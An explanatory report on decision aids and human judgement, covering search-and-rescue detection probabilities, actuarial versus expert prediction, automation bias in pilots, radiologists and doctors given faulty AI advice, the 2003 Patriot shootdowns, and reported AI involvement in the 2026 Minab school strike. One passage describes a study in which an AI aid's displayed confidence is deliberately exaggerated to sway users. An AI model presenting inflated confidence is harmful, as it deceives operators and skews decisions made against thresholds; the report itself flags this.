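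A search can cover an area and still miss someone in it. R163's crew flew tracks 0.7 nautical miles apart, which suited a search for a boat six to ten metres long. Nobody had told them that a boat was sinking or that people might be in the water. *SAC* (2021), the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's search guidance, warns that sweep width is much smaller for a person than for a vessel.

Suppose the sweep width was 0.7 nautical miles for a boat but only 0.1 for a person. At R163's track spacing, the coverage would be 1 for the boat and 0.14 for the person, and the exponential formula would give PODs of 63% and 13%. If the area had a 95% chance of containing the people before the search, the POD for a person implies that it would still have a 94% chance after the search failed. On these numbers, the right response to finding nobody was to search the same water again, more closely and in daylight.

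HM Coastguard argues that a similar sweep width would have been appropriate for several people in the water. A group is easier to see than one person, so 0.1 may be too pessimistic. The inquiry was not convinced that the wide spacing was suitable, and concluded that in such poor visibility the crew would probably have had to fly directly over people to see them. HM Coastguard's review cites the international manual's warning that visual searches at night are futile unless survivors have lights or flares. If so, R163's failure to see anyone was almost no evidence that nobody was there.

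Drift software would have been less reliable later in the day. BMT, which makes SARIS, tried to reproduce the whole drift, from the boat's last reported position at 02:21 to the discovery of the bodies about 11 hours later. Its *Drift Analysis Report for MAIB* (2023), written for British accident investigators, found that a simulation could connect the two points, but the best one needed wind measurements that did not exist until afterwards, and many others ended in the wrong place. Simulations using currents alone also diverged because the tide turned at different times in different models.

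A daytime search might therefore have needed to cover a much larger area than R163 did, and one drift forecast would not have been a safe basis for choosing that area. But searchers would have been able to see. The inquiry noted that R163 readily found bodies from the air that afternoon, although by then the fishing boat had reported where to look.

### What kinds of error were these?

| Kind of error | Example | What could have revealed or reduced it |
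|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | Planners put Aldridge's fall at least four hours too early | Questioning the crew again |
| Wrong model assumption | SAROPS simulated a drifting man after Aldridge had grabbed an anchored buoy | A scenario in which he reached one of the buoys nearby |
| Missed detection | R163 probably flew over or near people in the water | Calculating the POD for a person and searching again in daylight |
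| False belief outside the model | HM Coastguard thought it had rescued Charlie's passengers | Comparing the people on the *Valiant* with the details of the callers |
| Software failure | SAROPS froze during the search for Aldridge | A saved map and a way to plan by hand |

The software failure was the easiest to notice and did the least harm. The screens stopped working, so the team knew it had to improvise. The wrong time of Aldridge's fall produced a normal-looking map and precise search patterns, and only a person who doubted the account behind them could have found the mistake. The false belief about Charlie, that the people were already safe, was harder still to catch because it gave the coordinator no reason to run the software, however well calibrated its drift model was.

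A missed detection can also make the next search map wrong. The *Anna Mary* passed within a quarter of a mile of Aldridge, and the man keeping watch on its roof didn't see him. If a planner had logged that pass as a search and set the probability of detection too high, the next map would have directed aircraft away from him.

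## When should an operator override a calibrated probability?

Pete Winters was right to doubt the first map in the search for John Aldridge, because it depended on a wrong assumption about when he fell overboard. An operator has less reason to doubt an aid whose probabilities are calibrated, and a long line of psychology research suggests that operators should not override those probabilities.

### The case for never overriding

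In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether experts or formulas, given the same information, were better at predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. In a 1996 review, Grove and Meehl count about 20 comparisons made by 1954 between experts' informal conclusions and a formal method, which uses an equation, a graph or a table. The formal method did at least as well in every one.

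In Illinois in the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave each prisoner 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and work history, and added up the points to predict whether he would keep to his parole. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports an early comparison of this rule with two prison psychiatrists. When the rule predicted that a man would keep to his parole, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. When it predicted a violation, it was right 51% of the time, compared with 30% and 51%. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas the rule classified everyone.

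Later reviews found similar results. According to Recht, Grove and colleagues (2000) compared experts with formulas on 136 predictions. The formulas were at least five percentage points more accurate in 46% of them, and the experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) looked at 48 predictions. The formula did better in 52% of them, the expert did better in 10%, and there was little difference in 38%. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout draw a "Golden Rule" from this record: given the same evidence, statistical rules are at least as reliable as experts, and usually more so, at predicting social outcomes.

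Recht argues that the result is true almost by definition. If past cases are sorted into groups with identical data, the best Brier score for each group comes from stating the share of its cases in which the event happened. Any other number worsens the average score by the square of the difference. If an aid gives 20% to a group in which 20% of the events happen, an operator who raises every estimate to 30% makes the score worse by 0.01. Raising some and lowering others also makes it worse, unless the operator can tell the cases apart. Experience doesn't help an operator who has only the data that defined the group.

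The argument assumes that future cases resemble past ones. Recht points out that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. An operator who suspects that an aid is out of date has good reason to distrust it, but the remedy is to recalibrate it for everyone, because the error affects the whole group.

### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which the expert should overrule the formula. Suppose a table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday Glotz has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this should cut the probability to nearly zero, even if the table has been perfectly calibrated for years.

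The formula leaves out the broken leg because such injuries are too rare to appear in the data. The operator can see the leg, and it settles the question almost regardless of other factors. A search planner has a broken-leg case when a harbourmaster calls to say that the missing boat is tied up at the quay, a possibility the SAROPS map doesn't include.

Few exceptions are as clear as a broken leg. Suppose an operator declares an exception on 20 Fridays, but only four have a reason that strong. Glotz stays at home on those four and, at the usual rate, on one or two of the other 16. The operator, who predicted a night at home every time, is right on about six Fridays, whereas the table would have been right on about 14.

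Meehl proposed checking how often an expert has been right when claiming that a case is different. If the table has the better record in those cases, he advised ignoring the expert: "always the actuary will have the final word". The test is fair, but true broken-leg cases may be too rare for any operator to build up a record. The strength of the fact that makes the case different then has to justify the override.

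Recht objects that doctors and judges often consider benefits that such scores leave out. Those benefits can justify a different action threshold, and so a different decision, but they don't change the probability.

### Why calibration leaves room for improvement

Broken-leg cases are an extreme example of a more common situation, in which an operator can distinguish between cases that the aid scores the same. Suppose an aid gives each of 100 emergency calls a 20% chance of being real, and 20 of them are. The aid is calibrated. But an experienced dispatcher can pick out 20 calls that sound worse than the rest, and 12 of those (60%) are real, compared with eight of the other 80 (10%). If the dispatcher assigns those probabilities, they are also calibrated, but they separate real emergencies from false ones better, and the average Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.12.

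The override improves decisions only if the action threshold lies between 10% and 60%. Suppose a needless response does 3 units of harm and a missed emergency does 7, so the threshold is 30%. Following the aid means responding to none of the calls and missing 20 emergencies, for a total harm of 140 units. Responding only to the 20 worse-sounding calls means eight needless responses and eight missed emergencies, for a total of 80. With a threshold of 5%, the dispatcher's skill would change nothing, because every call would warrant a response.

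The aid's calibration record can't show whether the dispatcher has this skill. Someone must record the dispatcher's picks before anyone knows the outcomes. Twenty calls picked at random would include about four emergencies, and the chance of 12 or more would be well under one in 1,000. Three emergencies in five picks would be much weaker evidence, since random picks would do at least as well about 6% of the time.

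An aid's confidence can help show where people are likely to improve on it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had an AI system and groups of people separately check 1,918 AI-written sentences for factual accuracy. The AI was right on 87.7% of them and the people's majority vote on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the people's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall.

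The gain is probably slightly overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences. Overriding the AI on the other 1,638 sentences would have lowered accuracy, since the figures imply that the AI was right about 92% of the time on those and the people about 82%.

### How to combine a clue with the aid's probability

An operator who notices something new still has to decide how far to move the number. Suppose an aid gives a call a 10% chance of being a real emergency, and the dispatcher notices a clue that is six times as likely in a real emergency as in a false alarm. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

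new odds = old odds × 6 = (1/9) × 6 = 2/3.

Odds of two to three are a probability of 40%. Counting gives the same answer. Of 100 calls that the aid rates at 10%, ten are real and 90 are false. If the clue appears in six of the ten real calls and nine of the 90 false ones, six of the 15 calls with the clue are real, or 40%.

Of the 85 calls without the clue, only four are real, so a dispatcher who looks for the clue and doesn't find it should lower the probability to about 5%. Operators could easily overlook this step. If the dispatcher raises the probability to 40% for calls with the clue and leaves it at 10% for the others, the average will be 14.5%. Each increase is justified, but the probabilities are no longer calibrated because only 10% of the calls are real.

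### Counting the same clue twice

The calculation works only if the aid has not already used the clue. If it has, its 10% is the rate among calls that contain the clue, and without the clue it would have given about 2%. A dispatcher who then multiplies the odds by six will act on 40% when the true chance is 10%. The Copenhagen software processes the speech on the call, so its probability may already include a caller's alarming words, but it would not include a radio message from an ambulance crew who happened to see the patient. Search planners make the same mistake when they lower a scenario's weight because of a failed search that SAROPS has already counted.

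An operator's clue often overlaps partly with information the aid has already used. The clue may be six times as likely in real emergencies as in other calls overall, but only twice as likely among calls the aid scores the same. A score of 10% should then rise to 18%. Analysts need past cases with similar scores to find the correct ratio, which an operator's general experience of the clue will tend to exaggerate.

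In an experiment with radiologists, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), AI predictions did not improve performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and mistakenly treated them as independent of what they already knew. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls the second error correlation neglect. In its model, the benefit of an AI system depends partly on how much its information adds to what the person already has, so an accurate aid may add little if it draws on the same evidence as the operator.

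*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* suggests that people habitually average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they know something it lacks. This crude habit can do harm in both cases. If someone gives equal weight to the table and to their own guess about Professor Glotz, and guesses 70% on an ordinary Friday, averaging this with the table's 90% gives 80%, which is worse than the table alone. On the Friday of the broken leg they guess zero, and the average is 45%, which is far too high.

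One possible remedy is to ask operators how far the aid should adjust its forecast for information it has not used, rather than asking for a forecast of their own. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* recommends this approach and proves, in a simplified model, that it gives more accurate predictions when human judgement contains random error. It also makes double counting harder, since the operator has to name something the aid is missing. But the operator must know what information the aid has used, and with software that learns from raw speech or images, even the developers may not know.

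### When calibrated confidence misleads a sensible operator

So far, the operator has known what the clue was and how strong it was. In practice, an operator may have only the aid's probability and a feeling that an emergency is likely or unlikely. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved that becoming more willing to respond as either the probability or the operator's own confidence rises, which seems sensible, can prevent the best decisions. This holds even if the aid is perfectly calibrated and the operator's confidence is, on the whole, a good guide.

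An invented example with 200 calls shows how.

| Aid's probability | Dispatcher's own view | Calls | Real emergencies | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Unlikely | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| 40% | Likely | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| 60% | Unlikely | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 60% | Likely | 80 | 56 | 70% |

The aid is calibrated, because 40 of the first 100 calls and 60 of the other 100 are real. The dispatcher's view is informative too: 58% of the "likely" calls are real, compared with 34% of the "unlikely" ones. But among the calls the dispatcher thinks are unlikely to be emergencies, those the aid scores higher are real less often. This could happen if the aid gives high scores to calls with alarming words, and the dispatcher can often tell when the caller is only describing a first-aid class.

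With an action threshold of 30%, the best policy is to respond to every call except the 20 in the third row. No sensible dispatcher would arrive at this policy, because someone who responds to a doubtful call when the aid gives 40% will surely respond to an equally doubtful one at 60%. The best policy that fits that pattern is to respond to every call. At the earlier costs of 3 and 7 units, this costs 300 units, compared with 280 for the best policy overall.

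Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call an aid human-aligned if, whenever the aid's confidence and the operator's confidence are both at least as high in one group of cases as in another, the event happens at least as often in the first group. Some sensible policy is then the best policy, or close to the best if the condition only nearly holds.

They also show that this can be achieved by calibrating the aid separately for each level of the operator's own confidence. In the example, the aid would now show 20% for the third row and 70% for the fourth, and a dispatcher could simply respond to anything above 30%. The operator would have to state their confidence before seeing the number, which takes time, and the service would need enough past cases at each confidence level. The new number already includes the operator's doubt, so an operator who lowers it because of that doubt counts the doubt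 twice.

The evidence that alignment improves real decisions is mixed. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) analysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks, such as recognising a city from a photograph or sarcasm in a comment. People did better with AI advice on all four tasks, but even with it they outperformed the AI only on the city task, where alignment was closest. They warn against reading too much into this result, because the tasks differed in other ways.

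In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) recruited 703 people for an experiment using an online card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random, then saw a calibrated AI probability and could change their guess. When their first guess was poor, players in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to make the best guess afterwards.

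However, the experimenters varied alignment by changing which cards the players saw, so the groups also differed in how their own evidence misled them. A cleaner comparison kept the same selection of cards and changed only the AI's probabilities, using the separate calibration described above. This improved the final guesses by about two percentage points, a result that was well supported for players whose first guess had been good but only weakly supported for the others. Realigning an aid may be worth doing where it takes little effort, but this experiment gives little reason to expect a large benefit.

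Alignment may also make an aid easier to learn. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, show that with perfect alignment, an operator needs only one cut-off on the aid's scale for each level of their own confidence. With five levels of confidence and 100 possible values from the aid, the operator has to learn five cut-offs instead of what to do in 500 situations. The proof assumes that the operator finds out what happened in every case, whatever they decided. This is usually true for a doctor who starts antibiotics before the laboratory results arrive, but a coordinator who calls off a search may never find out.

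### Should an aid overstate its confidence?

If people give good advice too little weight, a designer might try to make the advice look stronger. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this on the same four kinds of task. People answered a question, saw advice with a level of confidence, and could then revise their answer. The advice, which in fact came from averaging earlier participants' answers, was roughly calibrated. On some tasks it was also much more accurate than the people receiving it. For example, it was right 90% of the time on dating paintings, compared with 64% for the people. Even so, people changed their responses only about half the time after seeing advice.

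Vodrahalli and colleagues modeled these reactions and used the model to find the display that should lead to the most accurate final answers. This display exaggerated the advice's confidence but never changed the recommended answer. In a test with new participants in Britain on two of the tasks, final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher with the exaggerated confidence than with the original. The gain was 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

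This can mislead the operator, as Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge, and they say that their method is not suitable for practical use. The deception would matter most to someone who applies an action threshold. Their formula pushes probabilities away from 50% in both directions. One setting that raises 50% to 73% would also lower a 2% chance of an emergency to 0.7%, so an operator with a threshold of 1% would wrongly hold back.

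Operators who see outcomes would probably also notice that the 90% forecasts come true less than 90% of the time, and start to discount them. The experiment could not detect this, because participants received no feedback on individual questions. It also did not include experts, who are more likely to know a decisive fact that the aid doesn't account for. An exaggerated probability would discourage them from overriding the aid in those cases, when they should.

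Later research offers more honest ways to get a similar benefit. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) also designed recommendations around how people respond to them, and compared recommendation algorithms in a simulated hiring task. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) studied fact-checking and found that people under-respond to AI mainly because they are overconfident in their own information. The best policy in their study let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones with the AI's prediction fully disclosed, though showing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. In life-or-death decisions, however, letting software decide the confident cases would remove the person who might notice something the software missed, like the broken leg.

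Overconfidence also makes an operator's certainty a poor reason to override. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 participants visual puzzles and told them that the AI advising them was right about 76% of the time. Before seeing any advice, participants solved only 37% of the puzzles, yet their confidence averaged 3.7 out of five. Each extra point of confidence cut the odds that they would accept conflicting advice by about 42%.

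### Questions to answer before overriding

A dispatcher with seconds to act can't answer all these questions during a call, so the ambulance service would have to answer some of them beforehand, including what information the aid uses and how earlier overrides turned out.

| Question for the operator | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| What do I know that the aid has not used? | With the same data, moving away from a calibrated rate makes predictions worse on average. |
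| Is it a fact I can check, or a feeling that this case is different? | A broken leg can justify an override by itself, but a feeling needs a record of success behind it. |
| How much more common is this clue in real cases than in false ones with the same score? | The ratio determines how far to move the probability, and part of the clue may already be in the score. |
| Would I have lowered the probability if the clue had been missing? | Using a clue only when it points one way spoils the calibration. |
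| Does the new probability fall on the other side of my action threshold? | If it doesn't, the better estimate leaves the decision unchanged. |
| Does the number on the screen already reflect my own view, or has someone exaggerated it? | A realigned number needs no further correction for the same doubt, and an exaggerated one cannot be compared with a threshold. |

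## Why do trained operators follow advice that is wrong?

Pilots, radiologists and other doctors in experiments have often followed a computer's wrong advice even when the instruments, images or case notes in front of them contradicted it. Real disasters are harder to attribute to this tendency, because the operators often had little time, poor information, or both.

### Omission, commission and complacency

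An operator makes an omission error by missing a problem that the aid did not flag, such as when a dispatcher overlooks a cardiac arrest because no warning appeared on the screen. A commission error means acting on a false recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it. For example, a dispatcher might respond to a warning by telling a caller to start chest compressions on a patient who is audibly talking.

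Automation bias can produce both. Complacency is reduced monitoring, and it can last for years without causing an error. A dispatcher who listens less carefully because software is also analyzing the calls is complacent on every call, but this does harm only when the software is wrong.

### The first experiments

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked whether people with an aid miss things they would otherwise have seen. They had 80 students use a simple flight simulator and gave half of them an aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, each student made eight flights of just over eight minutes, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker, which happened 100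 times in all.

The aid announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned its users that it could be wrong, but told them that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
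| False instructions obeyed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid obeyed all six false instructions. They did not think it was infallible. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it really announced 94%.

The last row of the table gets less attention than the first two. Aviation Today (2000) reported the error rates as cause for alarm about cockpit design but left out that students with the aid did better overall. With the aid, they got about 11 more of the 88 ordinary events right and about six fewer of the other 12. The aid would do more harm than good if each of those 12 events mattered about twice as much as an ordinary one, and in a real cockpit one of them might be an engine fire.

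Professional pilots made the same kind of error. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system gave a false engine-fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all of them shut down the engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not have been enough to justify a shutdown.

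Mosier, Skitka and Heers also found that pilots tended to remember seeing cues that had not been there. An operator who tells an accident inquiry that other instruments confirmed the warning may therefore be sincere but mistaken.

### Attention and workload

The usual explanation comes from Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the experiments, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found that complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete for attention with the automated one. An operator who has seen the aid work well gives it less attention. Usually nothing goes wrong, which strengthens the habit. They argued that automation bias depends on similar processes, so an operator may look at a gauge that contradicts the aid without taking in what it shows.

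The students' task fits this account because the joystick needed constant attention. But if the aid had simply freed attention for the joystick, students with the aid should have steered better than those without it. They did not, and they didn't find the work any easier either.

An eye-tracking study published in July 2026 is consistent with this. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham tracked the eyes of ten people as they read mammograms, first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. Of the cancers that the tool missed, the median reader detected 71% alone and 39% with the tool. The readers' eyes came to rest slightly less often (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47) and for slightly less time (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56).

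Those changes look too small to explain such a large fall in detection. Readers may not have looked at the tumour, which an average over the whole image could hide, or they may have looked at it and judged it harmless because the tool had not marked it.

When the tool wrongly marked healthy breasts as suspicious, readers correctly cleared 39% of them, up from 21% without the tool. Automation bias would predict the opposite. In one example, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a normal mammogram when working alone, but only two did so when the tool showed them three suspicious regions, scored at 35%, 35% and 10%. The low scores may have reassured readers, which would mean they were using the numbers and not just obeying the marks.

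### Is it a mistake to trust silence?

Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a cause, and so a remedy, before anyone has shown why the operator erred. Training operators to trust the aid less will not help if they erred for some other reason.

Operators also have good reason to rely somewhat on the absence of a warning. Suppose 100 of 10,000 women screened have breast cancer, and an aid marks the mammograms of 90% of the women with cancer and 10% of those without. It leaves 8,920 mammograms unmarked, and only ten of them show cancer. A radiologist who wants stronger evidence before recalling a woman whose mammogram is unmarked is following Bayes' rule, but is also less likely to catch the ten cancers the aid missed.

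In Chen's test, however, the tool had missed a cancer in 14 of the 20 cases that it treated as normal, so the absence of a flag was much weaker evidence of a normal case than it would be in a clinic. The test is good evidence that the absence of a flag sways readers, but it cannot show that they would be wrong to be swayed in ordinary screening, where aids make mistakes much less often.

### Radiologists shown false ratings

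Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested more explicit advice. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system, but the experimenters had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

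| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had practised for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023). Experience roughly doubled their chance of resisting a false suggestion, but they still gave the wrong rating in most such cases.

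These falls overstate the harm, because the radiologists in the first column also had the system's suggestions. Correct suggestions probably raised some of their scores, so the difference between the columns combines the benefit of good advice with the damage from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated. After a perfect start, nearly a third of its suggestions were wrong, an unusually abrupt change for any aid.

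Expertise gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the relevant scans as entirely normal without AI, but 23% when the AI falsely marked an aneurysm. The rate fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and did not change among very experienced ones. Each percentage is based on 30 readings, too few to show that experts are immune.

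### Doctors given faulty advice by language models

A language model can give reasons for a diagnosis, which a doctor can check but which may also make a false answer more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 that tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using such models and evaluating their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The experimenters gave half the doctors unaltered recommendations and gave the other half recommendations with errors inserted in three of the six cases.

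Doctors who received only unaltered advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received some faulty advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points. On a broader score for diagnostic reasoning, the two groups averaged 84.9% and 73.3%.

Those figures average over all six cases, and only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the three sound cases, the unadjusted gap on the faulty ones was about 29 points, and the doctors given faulty advice still got roughly 62% of those right. So most of the time they noticed the error or reached the right diagnosis despite it. All 44 doctors had taken the 20-hour course, so the training did not remove the problem, but the trial can't show whether it helped.

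A doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis after wrong advice might have made it anyway, so the error alone doesn't prove that the advice caused it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 study of trainee doctors reading breast images, counted a response as automation bias only if the trainee chose the same wrong category or treatment plan that the model had suggested. Some of these matches could still be coincidences, so the best comparison is with how often people make the same mistake without the advice.

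Most of these trials use written cases, which a doctor can reread. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested advice in live conversations, showing suggestions while the doctor was still questioning the patient, and again found signs of over-reliance. A doctor who accepts false advice at that stage may never ask the question that would have exposed it.

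### Do training and accountability help?

Skitka's group tested several remedies on another 144 students, who flew the simulator alone or in pairs. The group told some students that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, told others that they must, and taught the rest about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared beside every instruction.

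Only the lesson about the errors reduced commission errors. Crews who received it obeyed an average of 2.59 of the six false instructions, compared with 3.31 for crews told they must check and 3.84 for crews told they could check. None of the remedies reduced omission errors. A trained operator can learn to question a message, but when the aid misses something, nothing on the screen shows it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also found that pairs made as many errors as people working alone. This is discouraging for anyone who relies on a second signature as a safeguard, though the second crew members were not free to watch the instruments because the experimenters had given each of them 75 multiplication problems to solve.

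The results for accountability are mixed. Mosier and colleagues made some professional pilots answerable for their performance and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, whatever the experimenters had told them. But conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, so this does not show that a sense of responsibility can be instilled. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, found fewer errors among students who expected to justify their overall performance or accuracy.

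### The Patriot shootings

In all these experiments, the operators had access to the evidence against the advice and time to look at it. Accusing an operator of automation bias is fair only when both conditions hold.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar, and its computer classifies each one. The crew can authorise a launch or let the system fire automatically.

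The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004), the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The crew sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

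The British investigators thought that the Tornado's transponder, the device that should have answered the query, had probably lost power without warning its crew. A missile would not have answered either, so the silence fit the false classification, as did everything else available to the operators. They could not see the wider picture of who was flying where because the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

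Their training also encouraged them to fire. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising threats from around the world but spent little time on false alarms or the weapons Iraq actually had. According to the summary, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if the crew had waited. But waiting would have been a poor choice against a real missile, and the crew could not tell whether they faced one.

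Knowing how rare real missiles were might have helped the operators. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the computer had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would have been for friendly aircraft.

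Nobody can work that out in a minute under apparent attack, but commanders could have done so before the war. The British summary found that the criteria for classifying an object as an anti-radiation missile were far too broad for Iraq. The choice of settings, which the crew had inherited, was therefore the decision that most needed questioning.

On 2 April another battery shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 after the system classified it as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that the officer in charge ordered the launchers to a ready state but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. If this account is right, the officer misunderstood what the system would do next, which is a different failure from trusting its advice too much.

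The effect of hesitation also depends on what the operator has to do. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, wrote in 2004 that Patriot operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. An operator who hesitates lets the launch go ahead if the system fires unless vetoed, but prevents it if the system needs permission to fire.

The Defense Science Board concluded that a largely automatic system, run by people taught to trust it, was much better suited to a heavy missile attack than to a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended involving operators more. That would help only if they also had information to judge by, such as a link to the wider air picture, which the crew that shot down the Tornado lacked.

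### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The number of dead is uncertain. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to Egypt Independent, while EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths.

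The main public finding about responsibility comes from the UN mission, which found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that this was a war crime, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the investigators said American forces had acted recklessly. The mission cannot bring criminal cases.

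The Pentagon's investigation reached U.S. Central Command in April. Lawmakers demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but it was still unpublished in late October. Most of what the public knows about AI's role therefore comes from unnamed officials, whose accounts differ.

Reports agree that old information played a part. According to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, the school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency had nevertheless labelled the school as a target and passed the label to Central Command, Gizmodo reports, citing the *New York Times*. American officials have said that the military used the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence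 and helps plan strikes, to identify priority targets in the campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) adds that the system helped choose the weapons.

Accounts differ on whether AI contributed to the strike on the Iranian school. In March, officials told the *New York Times* that AI was unlikely to be the cause and that human error probably was. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported much the same from its own sources. In September, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. Officials involved in the Pentagon review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with old imagery and staffing cuts, according to a summary by Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The headline names only the first of these causes. In October, the retired general David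 Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision.

These accounts may all be true. Someone can label a target wrongly, software can recommend it years later because of that label, and another person can then approve it. Petraeus's point settles who decided, but not whether that person checked anything. If Maven drew on the agency's old label, its recommendation added no evidence to that label, and a reviewer who treated them as independent sources would have counted the same mistake twice. No public finding establishes that this happened.

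Unlike the Patriot crew, the planners had a stationary target, and the evidence against it was years old. The school had its own website. According to a *Los Angeles Times* report that The Decoder summarises, an analyst had noticed changes at the site long before the war, but nobody read the note because the military's systems were not connected.

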